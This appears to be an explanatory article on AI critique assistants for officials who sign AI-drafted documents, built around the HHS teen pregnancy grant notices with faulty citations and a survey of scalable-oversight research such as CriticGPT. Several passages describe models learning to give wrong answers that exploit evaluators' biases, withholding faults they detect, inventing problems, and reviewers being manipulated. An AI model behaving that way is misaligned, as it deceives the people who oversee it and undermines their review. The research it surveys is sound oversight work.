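# AI critique assistants for officials who review AI-drafted documents

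## What a critique assistant does when an official reviews an AI-drafted document

An AI critique assistant, or critic, reads a document before someone signs it and describes what seems to be wrong with it. Offices that draft with AI have begun to take an interest in critics because their staff cannot check everything the AI produces. The drafter is the AI system that writes the document, and the approver is the official, judge or lawyer who signs it and answers for it. The faults a critic looks for range from arithmetic errors and weak arguments to fabricated citations, which are references to sources that do not exist.

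### The teen pregnancy notices

A recent American case shows what an approver can miss. On 23 June 2026 the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) published two notices inviting applications for grants to prevent teen pregnancy. *Replicating Effective Teen Pregnancy Prevention (TPP) Programs* (2026) offered up to about $63.4 million to organisations that would repeat programmes with a proven record, and *Rigorous Impact Evaluation of Programs to Prevent Teen Pregnancy* (2026) offered about $8.3 million for trials of new ones. Both notices required grantees to teach "body literacy", roughly an understanding of how the healthy body works. HHS cited seven different works in footnotes to show that such teaching helps, and several of the footnotes appear in both notices.

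Those footnotes mattered because Congress reserves three quarters of the programme's grant money for approaches "proven effective through rigorous evaluation", and HHS itself had written that the country had almost no body literacy standards. Two counties and two non-profit organisations sued in July. Kate Talmor tried to trace each of the seven works and reported in a sworn declaration that she could not find five of them as HHS had cited them. Two seemed to be invented. The other three had not appeared in the journals that HHS named, although different journals had published articles with similar titles. The plaintiffs' lawyers added in their brief, which the advocacy group Public Citizen (2026) has published, that even these similar articles do not support what HHS claimed. According to Crosscheck's *The Footnotes Were the New Part* (2026), a secondary account of the declaration, one real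 article concerned sexually transmitted infections among adults with several partners, and another reviewed methods of family planning.

On 19 August, Judge Christopher Cooper of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia quoted Talmor's count in his *Memorandum Opinion* (2026) in *Hennepin County v. HHS*. He wrote that the notices referred to studies that appear either not to exist or not to support the claims, "a hallmark of AI-generated citations". He held that the new policy was probably arbitrary and capricious, meaning that the agency had not given adequate reasons for it, and stopped HHS from applying it while the case continues. Besides the citations, his grounds included undefined terms, the lack of evidence for a blanket abstinence requirement, and HHS's failure to say how far it had departed from its earlier policy.

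The count of five comes from one side, since Talmor is listed as counsel for the plaintiffs in the signature block of Hennepin County's *Plaintiffs’ Motion for 5 U.S.C. § 705 Stay and Preliminary Injunction* (2026). The ruling is preliminary, and the government argued that it did not have enough time to discuss the merits fully. A "hallmark" is also not a finding about who or what wrote the footnotes, as the Croatian news site 24sata points out in *Nova sramota Kennedyjeva ministarstva*. 24sata reports that HHS told *Newsweek* it does not comment on pending litigation. HHS also did not respond to NPR for *Congress passed $100 million for teen pregnancy prevention* (2026). According to NPR, about $100 million of the year's $101 million remained unspent in late September, though the cause is the dispute over the whole policy, not the footnotes alone.

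HHS had faced this problem before. In May 2025 a presidential commission under the health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., published the "Make America Healthy Again" report on children's health. HealthDay's *Community Health Grants Spared for Now* (2026), drawing on the *Washington Post*, reports that it had 522 footnotes, with at least 21 dead links and citations to some studies that do not exist. In Australia, the consulting firm Deloitte agreed in October 2025 to refund part of its fee of about A$440,000 for a report to the employment department on the welfare compliance system. An academic had found references to works that do not exist, and the report also contained an invented quotation from a court judgment. Deloitte's corrected edition disclosed the use of a generative AI model, but AI's role is not on record in the two HHS cases. Judges have also signed orders containing false citations.

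### From draft to signature

Suppose an office had put the larger HHS notice through a critic, though nobody has shown that HHS used a critic or a drafter. An official would first give the drafter a purpose and some material, perhaps the statute, the previous notice and the agency's priorities, and the drafter would return finished prose. The draft would include HHS's published claim that girls who have had lessons in body literacy are "much more likely to remain abstinent" than girls who have not. Two footnotes follow the claim, one of them to a 2012 review of how well certain family planning methods prevent pregnancy.

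The next step, which an office can easily skip, is to give the critic access to the sources. With the draft alone, the critic can notice that two paragraphs contradict each other, that a column of figures does not add up, or that a review of family planning methods is an odd source for a claim about abstinence. But it can only guess from its training data whether a cited article exists, and the drafter may have produced a false reference by guessing in the same way. A critic that can search a database of journals, or that has the article itself, can check the draft against outside evidence.

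The critic then receives the draft, the sources, and an instruction about what to look for. A critic told to check references will probably overlook a requirement that makes no sense, while one told to find anything doubtful may object to harmless wording. The office must also decide whether to include the drafter's brief and working notes. With the brief, the critic can check whether the draft does what the official asked. The notes may help it find a mistake, but they may equally lead it to repeat the drafter's faulty reasoning.

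The assistant returns a list of critiques, each a written statement of a specific fault in the draft together with the passage it concerns. For the footnote above, a critique might read: "Page 6, note 4. This journal did not publish the article. A similar article elsewhere reviews family planning methods and does not support the sentence about abstinence." The approver now knows where to look and has two claims to check, either of which may be wrong. The first is about whether the source exists. The second is the result of a support check, which tests whether a real source supports the claim it is cited for.

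A score would be less useful to the approver than a critique. An approver who learns that the notice scores 62 out of 100 for reliability knows that something may be wrong but not where, and has nothing to look up. A rewrite removes the evidence of a fault, sometimes without fixing the fault itself. A system that rewrote the HHS page might find the real article with the similar title, correct the name of the journal, and leave the sentence about abstinence unchanged. The approver would then see a tidy reference under an unsupported claim, and would be worse off than before. A rewrite is also a new draft that somebody has to check.

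The approver then decides, for each critique on the list, whether to change the draft, reject the critique as mistaken, or have someone investigate. How long this takes depends on the kind of fault. *How to Check AI’s Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026), written for the non-profit Free Law Project, sorts the errors AI systems make in legal work by what catches them. A lawyer can catch a case that does not exist by looking up the citation, and a real case that does not support the point by reading it carefully. To catch a ruling that a later court has overturned, lawyers use a citator, a service that tracks what became of each decision. Catching a weak argument or a needless concession takes a lawyer who knows the client and the case. The faulty HHS references belong to the first two kinds, which are the easier ones. Cooper's complaint that HHS had required abstinence teaching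 everywhere without explaining why is closer to the last kind, and an approver could not settle it by consulting any record.

Finally, the approver signs the document. The approver, not the critic or the company that sells it, is responsible for the whole document, including passages the critic did not comment on and problems that remain because the approver wrongly rejected a critique.

### Measuring a critic

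The seven works can illustrate the terms that researchers use. If Talmor's count is correct, five of the references are faulty and two are sound. Recall is the share of the real errors that a critic finds, and precision is the share of its flags that point to a real error. A false alarm is a flag on something correct. Three imaginary critics would score as follows.

| What the critic flags | Recall | Precision | False alarms |
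|---|---|---|---|
| The two invented works only | 2 of 5 (40%) | 2 of 2 (100%) | 0 |
| Four faulty works and both sound ones | 4 of 5 (80%) | 4 of 6 (67%) | 2 |
| All seven works | 5 of 5 (100%) | 5 of 7 (71%) | 2 |

The critic in the first row flags only bad references, but it misses three. That is about what one would expect from a search tool that accepts a near match on the title. The critic in the last row catches every bad reference because it flags all the references, and its precision looks respectable only because most of them are bad.

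False alarms do more harm when a document contains fewer errors. Suppose a report has 522 references, of which 21 are false. These figures echo the "Make America Healthy Again" report but are not meant to describe it. If the critic finds all 21 and wrongly flags just 5 per cent of the 501 sound references, it raises about 25 false alarms, and its precision is 21 out of 46, or 46 per cent. More than half of its flags waste the approver's time, even though it judged about 95 per cent of all the references correctly. An approver who has investigated a dozen false alarms may well start ignoring the flags.

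Precision is fairly easy to measure in an office, because somebody can check each flag. Recall is harder, since nobody knows how many errors a real document contains. Experimenters therefore often plant known errors in a document and count how many the critic or the human reader finds. This gives a firm number, but the planted errors may not resemble the ones a drafter makes.

None of these figures describes what the approver does with the flags. Automation bias is the tendency to rely on a machine's output, or on the absence of a warning, instead of checking for oneself. In the earlier example, where the critic reports only the two invented works, an approver who deletes those two and signs without reading further has relied on the absence of flags on the other three. Having seen the critic catch two bad references, the approver may feel more confident than someone who had no critic at all.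 Cutting a sound reference because the critic wrongly flagged it would also be automation bias.

Critics are part of scalable oversight, the field of research on helping people supervise AI work that they cannot evaluate unaided. The HHS notices are a poor example of this difficulty, because a lawyer traced all seven references within about three weeks of publication, and any official with access to the journals could have done so sooner. Review is harder when a document is long, such as one with 522 footnotes, or when it requires expertise the approver lacks, such as a notice that depends on a statistical analysis the approver was never trained to read. When the approver lacks the expertise, more time is not enough, but a critic can explain the fault in a way that a person without specialist training can follow and test.

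### Where opinion divides

Supporters of AI critics hold that a specific critique restores the approver's judgment by turning an unmanageable document into particular questions that a person can answer. Sceptics reply that an approver who defers to the drafter will also defer to the critic, which gives the office another layer of machine output to trust. Some would limit the critic to checks against records, such as whether a cited article exists, and leave interpretation and argument to people. Others would give it a wider role only if it is independent of the drafter, because two similar systems may make the same mistake and the critic would then miss it. An office could adopt both of the last two views.

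Much of this disagreement is about facts. The supporters' case requires critics to find important errors besides false citations, and approvers to weigh critiques rather than simply obey them. If approvers simply obey, the sceptics are right even about a critic that finds most errors. The case for independence depends on how often the drafting and critiquing models make the same errors, and on whether a different model, different sources or a different instruction is enough to make their errors differ. It is also unclear whether one critic is enough, or whether the approver should see a defence of the draft before deciding. Use outside the laboratory raises the further questions of whether the law lets a machine's check replace the signer's own, and whether busy officials will read the critiques at all.

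## The case that critiques let people judge work they could not judge alone

People who favour critics start from the common experience that it is easier to confirm a fault someone has pointed out than to find it. Looking up all 522 references in a report would take an official days, but if a critic names the doubtful ones, the official needs only a few minutes for each. The official still makes every decision, but can review a document that would otherwise be too long or too specialised.

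The argument grew out of a problem in training AI models. Developers train chatbots partly through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people compare a model's answers and training pushes the model towards the ones they prefer. If people miss a flaw, training can reward it. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues at OpenAI (2022) warned that a model could learn to give wrong answers that exploit human biases and look good to a careless evaluator. They hoped that an equally capable critic would help people notice the errors.

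McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues at OpenAI (2024) argue in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* that AI models will keep getting more intelligent and people will not, so people need tools to judge what the models produce. Maja Trębacz, a member of that team, said in the talk *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* that people's ability to verify code has to grow as quickly as AI's ability to write it. Otherwise, people lose reliable control over the code.

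### Why a critique might be easier to judge than a draft

This case assumes that judging a critique is easier than judging the work itself, as Saunders and colleagues state. One of their practice tasks shows the ideal case. A model receives a long list of conditions and has to set a handful of letters to true or false so that every condition holds. Someone checking the answer unaided has to go through the whole list. If a critique names one condition that the answer breaks, the checker needs to look only at that one, however long the list is.

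The researchers also borrow an analogy from complexity theory, the study of how much computation different problems need. Theorists use the name NP for the class of problems whose solutions can be checked quickly, even if they are hard to find, as with a large sudoku. A person who can only demonstrate good answers can train a model on problems they can already solve, while a person who can check answers can also train it on problems in NP. With a critic, the person can go a level higher, to questions of the form "is there an answer to which nobody can raise a valid objection?", because they only have to recognise a valid objection, not search for one. The analogy shows how much critics could help in principle, but it assumes that the person makes no mistakes when checking and that the model has unlimited computing power for its search, and neither assumption holds in an office.

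The assumption also has to hold for false critiques. Suppose a critic reports that a statistical analysis should have accounted for the participants' ages. An approver who knows no statistics cannot tell whether the omission matters, and finding out may take as long as reviewing the analysis. On some subjects, the questions raised in judging the work never get simpler. Saunders and colleagues give the example of a plan to solve climate change, where judging the plan raises hard economic questions, and judging the answers to those may require predictions about the climate.

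A critique can show that a document has a fault but not that it has none. When the critic reports no faults, the approver must either review the draft unaided or trust that the critic missed nothing.

### The experiment with summaries

Saunders and colleagues tested the idea on summaries of what a passage says about one topic. In one of their examples, the passage is about a quiet king who turns out to be a character in the video game Minecraft, and the topic is the story's setting. In the model's summary, the setting is a medieval kingdom. According to the critique, the summary should mention the video game, and a reader can confirm this at the end of the passage.

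OpenAI paid contractors to write more than 6,000 questions and summaries about some 2,000 stories, Wikipedia articles and web pages. The contractors also wrote critiques of a language model's summaries and judged which of the model's own critiques were helpful. The researchers then trained a single model on all of these examples, so the same model wrote summaries and criticised them.

In the main experiment, labellers had to list as many faults as they could in a summary of a passage. A third of the summaries came from the model, a third from a labeller trying to do the job well, and a third from the same labeller trying to mislead by including a flaw that was hard to spot. Half of the labellers worked alone. The other half also saw up to eight critiques by the model, ordered by how helpful the model rated them, which they could adopt with a click and then edit. Labellers had no time limit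 and were instructed to read only as much of the passage as the task required.

Labellers with critiques found about 50% more faults than those without and took about as long. Labellers working alone criticised 54% of the summaries written by the model, and those with help criticised 78%. The average rating fell from 5.6 to 4.9 out of 7. Most of the additional faults were minor, and most concerned information the summary had left out. The number of major and critical faults also rose, though by less. Labellers edited only 15.3% of the critiques they adopted.

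A labeller who sees eight suggestions may accept some that are wrong, so a longer list of faults is not necessarily a better one. To address this, the researchers used misleading summaries whose writers had recorded the deliberate flaw in each, and counted how often other people found it. Labellers found it 27% of the time alone and 45% of the time with critiques, each figure with a margin of about five points. The paper's list of contributions gives the increase as 50%, but the two rates imply about two thirds. The writers also judged whether the other faults on each list were real. They accepted 71% of those found with help and 73% of those found without, so the extra critiques were about as sound as the rest.

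This is good evidence that critiques help people find more real faults, but weaker evidence that they let people judge work they could not judge alone. The passages were short enough that a labeller needed at most about ten minutes, and anyone who read the whole passage carefully could have judged the work without the critic. Saunders and colleagues acknowledge that the result might not carry over to harder tasks. Even with help, labellers missed more than half of the deliberate flaws, and human critiques were substantially more helpful than the model's.

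### Faults that a model detects but does not explain

A critic can miss a fault because it has no sign that anything is wrong, or because it picks up a sign but fails to turn it into a critique that a person can use. Saunders and colleagues tried to measure the second kind of failure. They had already trained the model to answer yes or no when asked whether a summary contains flaws, and they could read off the probability it gave to "yes".

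To compare how well the model detects flaws with how well it explains them, the researchers had it write two summaries and then chose the better one in two ways. In the first, they picked the summary to which the model gave the lower probability of flaws. In the second, the model critiqued each summary, people judged how valid and severe the critiques were, and the researchers picked the better summary based on those judgments. If the probabilities lead to better choices than the critiques do, the model has information about quality that its critiques leave out. The researchers call this difference the gap between discriminator and critique.

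For the summaries, the probabilities led to better choices than the critiques did. The gap stayed about the same size from the smallest model to the largest, so there was no sign that larger models alone would close it. On the practice tasks, critiques did worse on the lists of conditions but better on adding numbers and reading comprehension. Critiques have a built-in advantage because someone or something checks each one, while nobody checks the probabilities.

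When a model marks work down but cannot say why, the work does not always have a fault. The model may have learned to recognise the style of a labeller who makes many mistakes, and may then mark down a good summary by the same person. People also judge correctly without being able to say why. For example, almost everyone can tell that a photograph shows a cat, but few could explain what rules out a dog. Still, a model may detect some real faults that it cannot explain, and the researchers suggest that such faults may be a core difficulty in making AI systems trustworthy. A critic that doubted a page of a grant notice but could not say what was wrong with it would help an approver no more than a bare score would.

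### CriticGPT

Two years later, McAleese and colleagues studied critiques of computer code instead of summaries, using a much stronger model. They built their critic, CriticGPT, on GPT-4, the model behind ChatGPT at the time. Their main difficulty was that the people who rate a critique often cannot tell whether it is right, especially when it makes an obscure claim. So they created bugs that they knew about in advance. Contractors inserted a subtle bug into code that ChatGPT had written and described it as if they had caught it during a review. To keep the bugs hard to find, the contractors tried each one on an existing critic and aimed for bugs that it missed at least once in three attempts.

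The same contractor then ranked four critiques of the altered code, three by models and one made from the contractor's own description. The contractor also scored each from 1 to 7 on whether it caught the planted bug, whether it missed anything severe, whether it contained trivial complaints or invented problems, and how good it was overall. The researchers trained a separate model to predict the overall rankings, then trained the critic to write critiques that this model would score highly. Critics trained only on unaltered code did far worse. The researchers suspect that, without a known bug to go by, the raters agreed too seldom for the model to learn much.

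A final step controls how many faults the critic reports. CriticGPT quotes a piece of code and comments on it, and the researchers can force it to start another quotation when it would otherwise stop. For each piece of code they collected 28 candidate critiques and kept the one with the highest value of

score + λ × number of quoted passages,

where the score comes from the model that predicts rankings and λ is a number that the researchers choose. With a higher λ the critic writes longer critiques, which catch more real bugs and include more invented ones. In their standard setting a critique had four quotations on average. The researchers say that they do not know which balance is best.

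One example shows how CriticGPT can help. A user asks for a function that opens files only inside a folder called "safedir". ChatGPT's code checks that the file's address begins with that folder's name. CriticGPT flags that a folder with a similar name could be used to get around the check, and a reader can quickly confirm this by imagining a folder called "safedir2". In the same review, CriticGPT overstates how serious several other issues are.

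The researchers compared CriticGPT with paid reviewers who had a median of five years' Python programming experience and spent a median of about 50 minutes on each piece of code. CriticGPT and ordinary ChatGPT both caught substantially more planted bugs than the reviewers did, though the paper shows the catch rates only in a bar chart, without exact percentages. In blind comparisons, contractors preferred CriticGPT's critiques to the human ones more than 80% of the time. The researchers attributed the reviewers' weaker results mainly to their shorter lists of comments, then to gaps in their knowledge and the difficulty of the bugs.

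The lead was smaller on naturally occurring errors, where contractors preferred CriticGPT's critiques to human ones in 62.8% of comparisons. In the paper, they also preferred CriticGPT to ChatGPT about 63% of the time, which is the figure given in OpenAI's announcement, *Finding GPT‑4’s mistakes with GPT‑4* (2024). An earlier rater had already caught these "natural" errors, which makes them easier for people than the planted ones. Neither set includes the errors that matter most to an approver, which are the ones a drafter makes and nobody notices.

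In a smaller test, CriticGPT looked for problems in ChatGPT answers that one contractor had rated flawless, most of which had nothing to do with code. When it reported a problem, a contractor reviewed the answer again with the critique at hand, and in 24% of these cases agreed that the problem substantially lowered the rating. Without critiques, a second contractor gave a similarly poor rating to only 6% of "flawless" answers. The comparison favors CriticGPT, because the 24% covers only answers in which it reported a problem, and the reviewers had read its critique before they judged. Still, the test suggests that answers a person rates flawless can contain real faults that a critic can find.

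#### People and critic together

In the teamwork experiments, contractors wrote critiques on a review form that already contained CriticGPT's comments. Other contractors preferred these critiques to those of an unassisted person 60.4% of the time. The teams covered more of the serious problems than people alone, and about as many as CriticGPT alone. Their critiques included fewer invented bugs and trivial complaints than CriticGPT's, but more than those of unassisted people. OpenAI adds that trainers sometimes made rating mistakes after seeing problems the model had invented.

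The contractors mostly kept or deleted the critic's comments, and seldom reworded one or added their own. Filtering comments this way raises precision but does little for recall. An approver who does the same will remove some of a critic's false alarms, but will probably miss whatever the critic missed. The experiments on reliance address how well people choose which comments to delete.

#### Where CriticGPT did not help

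A less well-known experiment comes closest to testing whether critiques let people judge work they could not judge alone. The researchers collected pairs of solutions to difficult programming-contest problems, one of which passed the automatic tests and one of which failed. Contractors had 20 minutes to pick the correct solution and could not run the code. They chose correctly less often as the problems got harder, which is when a critic ought to be useful, but critiques did not significantly improve their accuracy. The researchers suspect the critic was at a disadvantage because they had sampled ChatGPT many times to obtain each solution but gave the critic only one attempt.

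This test used an early critic without the search step, and a stronger one might do better. It was still a better test of the supporters' claim than the preference ratings, because the answer key came from a program rather than a person's opinion, and because the work was hard enough that people needed the help.

McAleese and colleagues also examined the gap between detecting flaws and explaining them, and their result differed from the 2022 one. They trained models only to detect whether someone had tampered with a piece of code. In the 10% of cases where the largest of these models was most confidently wrong, critics still caught the bug about 54% of the time. Asking a model to write a critique can evidently reveal faults that a simple verdict misses. The researchers concluded that their detectors were a poor measure of what the model could do, and left the gap to future work.

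### What changed after 2024

Developers have since replaced the models in both papers. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025) write in the post *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* that CriticGPT suited simpler tasks and was not suitable for deployment. They trained a new reviewer as part of OpenAI's coding models, and it can read a whole software project and run the code. When they gave these abilities to GPT-5, it caught more critical problems and raised fewer false alarms than it did with only the changed lines. For an office, the equivalent would be a critic with access to the statute, the earlier notices and the cited articles.

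The priorities have changed as well. CriticGPT's developers wanted to catch more bugs. Trębacz and colleagues accept somewhat lower recall in return for precision, because people stop using a noisy tool. They want a flag to appear only when its expected benefit is positive:

P(correct) × cost saved − cost of human verification − P(incorrect) × cost of a false alarm.

Suppose an official needs 10 minutes to check a flag, a correct flag saves an hour of later repairs, and a false one wastes another 5 minutes. Flags are worth showing if more than about 23% of them are correct. If the flags concern wording and a correct one saves only 8 minutes, they are not worth showing even if all of them are correct. A false citation that could help persuade a court to suspend a policy does far more harm than an hour of lost work, so an office might reasonably accept many more false alarms than a programmer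 would. The preference for precision is a judgement about ordinary programming work, and policy offices would have to make their own judgement.

The same post offers some new evidence for the supporters' main argument. The reviewer caught a large share of the severe problems that people had already confirmed, using a small fraction of the computation it took to write the code. But when the researchers cut the reviewer's computing budget, recall fell faster on model-written code than on human-written code. The test also included only known problems, as the post acknowledges, so it could not credit the reviewer for finding new ones or count those that everyone had missed.

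In daily use, the reviewer commented on 36% of the changes written entirely by OpenAI's Codex, and 46% of those comments led the author to alter the code. For changes written by people, the figure was 53%. The comments are therefore worth acting on fairly often, though some of the alterations may have been unnecessary, especially as authors often had Codex make them. Trębacz and colleagues warn that teams could start to treat a clean review as a guarantee of safety.

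Other studies have a model, rather than a person, act on the critiques. *RefCritic* (2025) rewards a critic for judging correctly whether a solution is right and for writing comments that lead another model to a better one. *Critique-RL* (2025) also has an answering model revise its work after reading a critique. It examined 600 critiques that had turned a wrong answer into a right one, and found that 96.2% had judged the answer correctly and 93.3% were of high quality. The sample left out every critique that had failed, so the figures are weak evidence of the critic's general reliability. A comment that helps a model fix its algebra also may not make sense to a person who has to decide whether the comment is true.

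#### A direct test of the assumption

Wen, Lou and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing*, tested whether judging a critique is easier than judging the answer. They gave multiple-choice questions from Chinese examinations to 32 graduates, most with experience of full-time data labelling. At the first stage, people answered the questions. At the second, they saw two answers with reasoning, wrote a critique and gave their own answer. At the third, they also saw two such critiques. When people had written all the answers and critiques, accuracy rose at each stage in all five subjects, including from 66% to 83% to 91% in school mathematics.

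Some of that increase comes from pooling several people's work. With the same total effort, a majority vote among people answering separately would have reached 82% in mathematics and 84% on civil service questions, where judging critiques reached 86%. Beyond the effect of pooling, judging critiques brought a real gain in mathematics and a small one on the civil service questions.

The second experiment is closer to an approver's situation. The researchers chose mathematics and English questions too hard for most participants, and had AI models write both the answers and the critiques. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

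| Questions and AI model | AI alone | Person alone | Person judging AI answers | Person judging AI critiques too |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, smaller model | 46.1 | 43.8 | 53.1 | 56.3 |
| Mathematics, larger model | 63.3 | 43.8 | 68.8 | 70.3 |
| English, smaller model | 52.3 | 34.4 | 59.4 | 67.2 |
| English, larger model | 65.6 | 34.4 | 67.2 | 64.1 |

People who judged the AI's answers did better than they did alone and slightly better than the AI did alone, which is encouraging for human review. Critiques added much less, raising accuracy by 2 to 8 points in three settings and lowering it by 3 in the fourth, where people's answers were also worse than the AI's. Adding critiques of those critiques lowered accuracy in three of the four settings. When Wen and colleagues had a model criticise its own answers and then its own critiques, without people, they found little improvement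 in most cases. The assumption held up fairly well for work written by people, but less clearly for work by an AI that was already better than they were.

Other recent experiments have also had mixed results. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) found that an AI fact-checking assistant made people more accurate, though this depended on the kind of help it gave. *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) found no overall gain from two simple forms of help. Its reanalysis of an earlier, more hopeful study suggests that people did well there partly because they knew things the model did not.

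### From summaries and code to policy documents

In each of these experiments, someone had a way to check the work. Labellers could compare a summary with its passage, contractors knew which bug they had planted, and examination boards had published the right answers. To apply the results to a grant notice or a regulation, one has to ask what the document could be checked against.

An approver can check some faults using only the document and its sources. *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (2026) applies the planted-error method to research manuscripts. The researchers changed a number in the abstract so that it no longer matched the results, reversed the direction of a trend, or turned "performs comparably to prior methods" into a claim to outperform them all. Each error contradicts something elsewhere in the manuscript. Policy drafts contain similar errors, such as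 a total in the summary that differs from the budget annex. HHS's sentence about body literacy and abstinence is another example, if the article cited in the footnote contains no such claim. A critique can quote both conflicting passages, and the approver needs only to compare them.

*Beyond Imitation* (2026), a benchmark for AI systems that review research papers, also uses planted errors because they give unambiguous targets. Researchers who tried the accompanying review system found it useful for their work. But this system and others often failed when someone deliberately manipulated them, and an office that receives drafts from outside parties would have to account for this.

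Other faults can't be checked against a known answer, and people then disagree about the critiques as well. Saunders and colleagues found that two labellers agreed about which of two critiques was better around 75% of the time, about as often as they agreed about which of two summaries was better. If critiques were much easier to judge, one would expect more agreement about them. McAleese and colleagues found that contractors often disagreed about which critique was better, but agreed much more when they had a known bug to refer to. Without a known answer, judging a critique may be as much a matter of opinion as judging the draft.

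Experts can supply a partial substitute. In *FindTheFlaws* (2025), experts marked the errors in long answers, so researchers can check whether a model's critique matches a flaw that an expert found. This works less well where experts legitimately notice different things. *Artificial Intelligence Can Match Domain Experts in Evidence Extraction and Critical Appraisal* (2026) asked experts and AI models for the limitations of papers on microbes and cancer. The experts generally named different, complementary limitations, while the models tended to name the same ones. A critic that agreed with one expert would have missed much of what the others saw, and a score based on that expert would not have shown it.

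Policy work also involves choices that are open to criticism but still defensible. *UnexpectedParrots* (2026), a study of AI critiques of experiment designs, had people rate each critique from 0 to 3. A 3 meant that ignoring the critique could seriously damage the study. A 2 meant that the critique was valid but the researcher could reasonably choose to live with the problem. Many critiques of a grant notice would get a 2. For example, a critic might object that a two-month deadline shuts out small charities, but the official may already know this and have decided that the money must go out before the end of the year. Because a draft may be right despite a correct critique, nobody can list all the "errors" a critic ought to find, and recall is no longer very meaningful.

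A critic can still help here by asking a question instead of diagnosing a problem. *Beyond Human-Likeness* (2026), which compares human and AI reviews of scientific papers, distinguishes naming a weakness from asking authors to clarify or explain something. Judge Cooper found the abstinence requirement unexplained. If a critic had asked, "Where does the notice give the reason for this requirement?", the approver could have searched the notice and found none. With that question, an approver can confirm a missing reason as easily as a missing reference, although judging whether a given reason is good enough still takes knowledge of the policy.

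Policy documents are a harder case than the experiments for two other reasons. First, OpenAI says that CriticGPT dealt with errors that can be located in one place, and that errors spread over many parts of an answer remained for future work. A notice's aims, eligibility rules and budget can each be sensible but not fit together, and a critic that attaches each comment to one passage may miss this. Second, OpenAI wanted better ratings for training, so a critic was useful if it improved people's judgements on average over thousands of answers. An approver signs one document and is responsible for any error that gets through. The experiments with labellers and contractors measured average improvement, and none of them had officials review policy drafts with planted faults, with and without a critic.

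## The case that approvers will defer to the critic as well

Sceptics expect an experiment with officials and policy drafts to go worse than the ones with summaries and code. Most accept that AI critics find real faults. But they argue that an official who trusts a draft because she cannot check it is often no better able to check a critique, so she may end up trusting the critic as well.

### How a review becomes a formality

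Suppose an official has to approve a 90-page grant notice by the end of the day. She has run health programmes for years but has no training in statistics, and the notice relies on a statistical analysis to justify how it divides the money. The critic returns six critiques. According to one, the trial behind a key claim was too small to support it.

She can't tell whether that is right, for the same reason she couldn't judge the analysis in the draft. She can judge the wording, and the critique is specific and refers to the right page, but a critique of an invented fault can look just as good.

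The other five critiques are easier, and the whole list takes her half an hour. Reading the notice properly, at two minutes a page, would take three hours. By the sixth item she feels that she has reviewed the notice, although she has looked at perhaps eight of its pages. Her questions also come from the list, so if most of the critiques concern references and figures, she is unlikely to wonder whether the eligibility rules exclude the charities the programme is for.

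If the critic lists no faults on page 40 of a draft, it may have found nothing wrong there, missed something, or not been instructed to look for that kind of fault. The official can't tell which from the list, and she assumes the page is sound. If the critic has been right all year, the lack of a critique is real evidence for that assumption, and an official short of time has good reason to look elsewhere. But her trust is based on the faults that the critic finds well, and she now extends it to faults that the critic finds badly or not at all.

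She then signs the notice, and the file shows that the critic raised six points, that she accepted four and dismissed two, and that she gave her approval at 4.40 p.m. An auditor would find every step in order. Her signature certifies only that a process ran, though the public will take it to mean that somebody judged the contents. The file also makes it safer for her to agree with the critic than to disagree. If she dismisses a critique that later proves correct, the file will link her to the mistake, whereas if she accepts a wrong one, the notice loses a sound sentence and probably nobody will realize.

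### The two errors in automation bias

Psychologists described this pattern long before language models existed, in people who work with automatic monitoring and decision aids. Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, reviewed the experiments and concluded that imperfect aids lead people to make errors of omission and commission. In an error of omission, a person misses a problem because the machine did not point it out, as when an official overlooks a fault on page 40 that the critic did not flag. In an error of commission, a person follows the machine's wrong advice, as when the official deletes a sound claim because the critic wrongly called the supporting trial too small.

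In an error of commission, the approver has the false critique in front of her and could check it against the source. An error of omission gives her no critique to check, so asking approvers to look harder at each critique does not help with the faults that no critique mentions.

Parasuraman and Manzey explain both errors largely through attention. They found that complacency, a failure to monitor an automatic system closely enough, occurs when people have several tasks at once and the manual ones compete with the automated one. An approver with a queue of documents is in that position. Complacency affected experts as well as novices, and simple practice did not eliminate it. They also found that training and instructions did not prevent automation bias, which affected teams as well as individuals, so requiring a second signature may not solve the problem.

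The review covers studies published up to 2010, whose aids typically gave a warning or a recommendation. A critique gives a reason that the reader can sometimes test, and supporters think this makes a large difference. More recent experiments on how people respond to AI advice bear directly on this claim. Still, the concern has carried over to current systems. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024), in *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, a brief for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University, warn that automation bias can erode a user's ability to meaningfully control an AI system.

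### When a critic leaves the approver worse off

A little arithmetic shows how much attention an approver can afford to lose. Let *h* be the share of faults that the approver finds alone, *r* the critic's recall, and *u* the share that the approver still finds among the faults the critic missed. If the approver acts on every correct flag, the two together find

*r* + (1 − *r*) × *u*.

The critic helps when this is greater than *h*. Suppose that an official working alone finds 30% of the false references and 50% of the weak arguments in the drafts she reviews, while the critic finds 95% of the false references but only 10% of the weak arguments. These numbers are invented, but the critic's pattern is plausible.

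| Kind of fault | Official alone | With critic, reading as carefully as before | With critic, reading only the list |
|---|---|---|---|
| False references | 30% | 96.5% | 95% |
| Weak arguments | 50% | 55% | 10% |

With the critic, the official catches more false references even if she stops reading altogether. For weak arguments, her catch rate rises by at most five percentage points. She catches fewer than she would alone if a slight drop in vigilance lowers her success rate on the weak arguments the critic missed from 50% to below about 44%. The sceptical argument is therefore strongest for faults that critics find poorly and people find fairly well.

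### Rules that legitimise without correcting

Governments often respond to worries about automation by requiring a human reviewer. Ben Green (2022) surveyed 41 such policies in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*. Some restrict decisions made solely by a machine, some require that officials keep the discretion to overrule it, and others call for "meaningful" human involvement. Green argues that all of these policies assume people can oversee algorithms effectively, and that policymakers have not examined this assumption.

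Green finds that the evidence suggests the opposite. Judging an algorithm's output can be harder than producing an answer without it, and people concentrate on whatever the algorithm highlights. Working conditions make this worse. Green told the *Financial Times* that overseers often have many cases to review on a tight schedule, as reported in Hindi (2025), *Green: Can having a human reviewer make algorithms fairer?*

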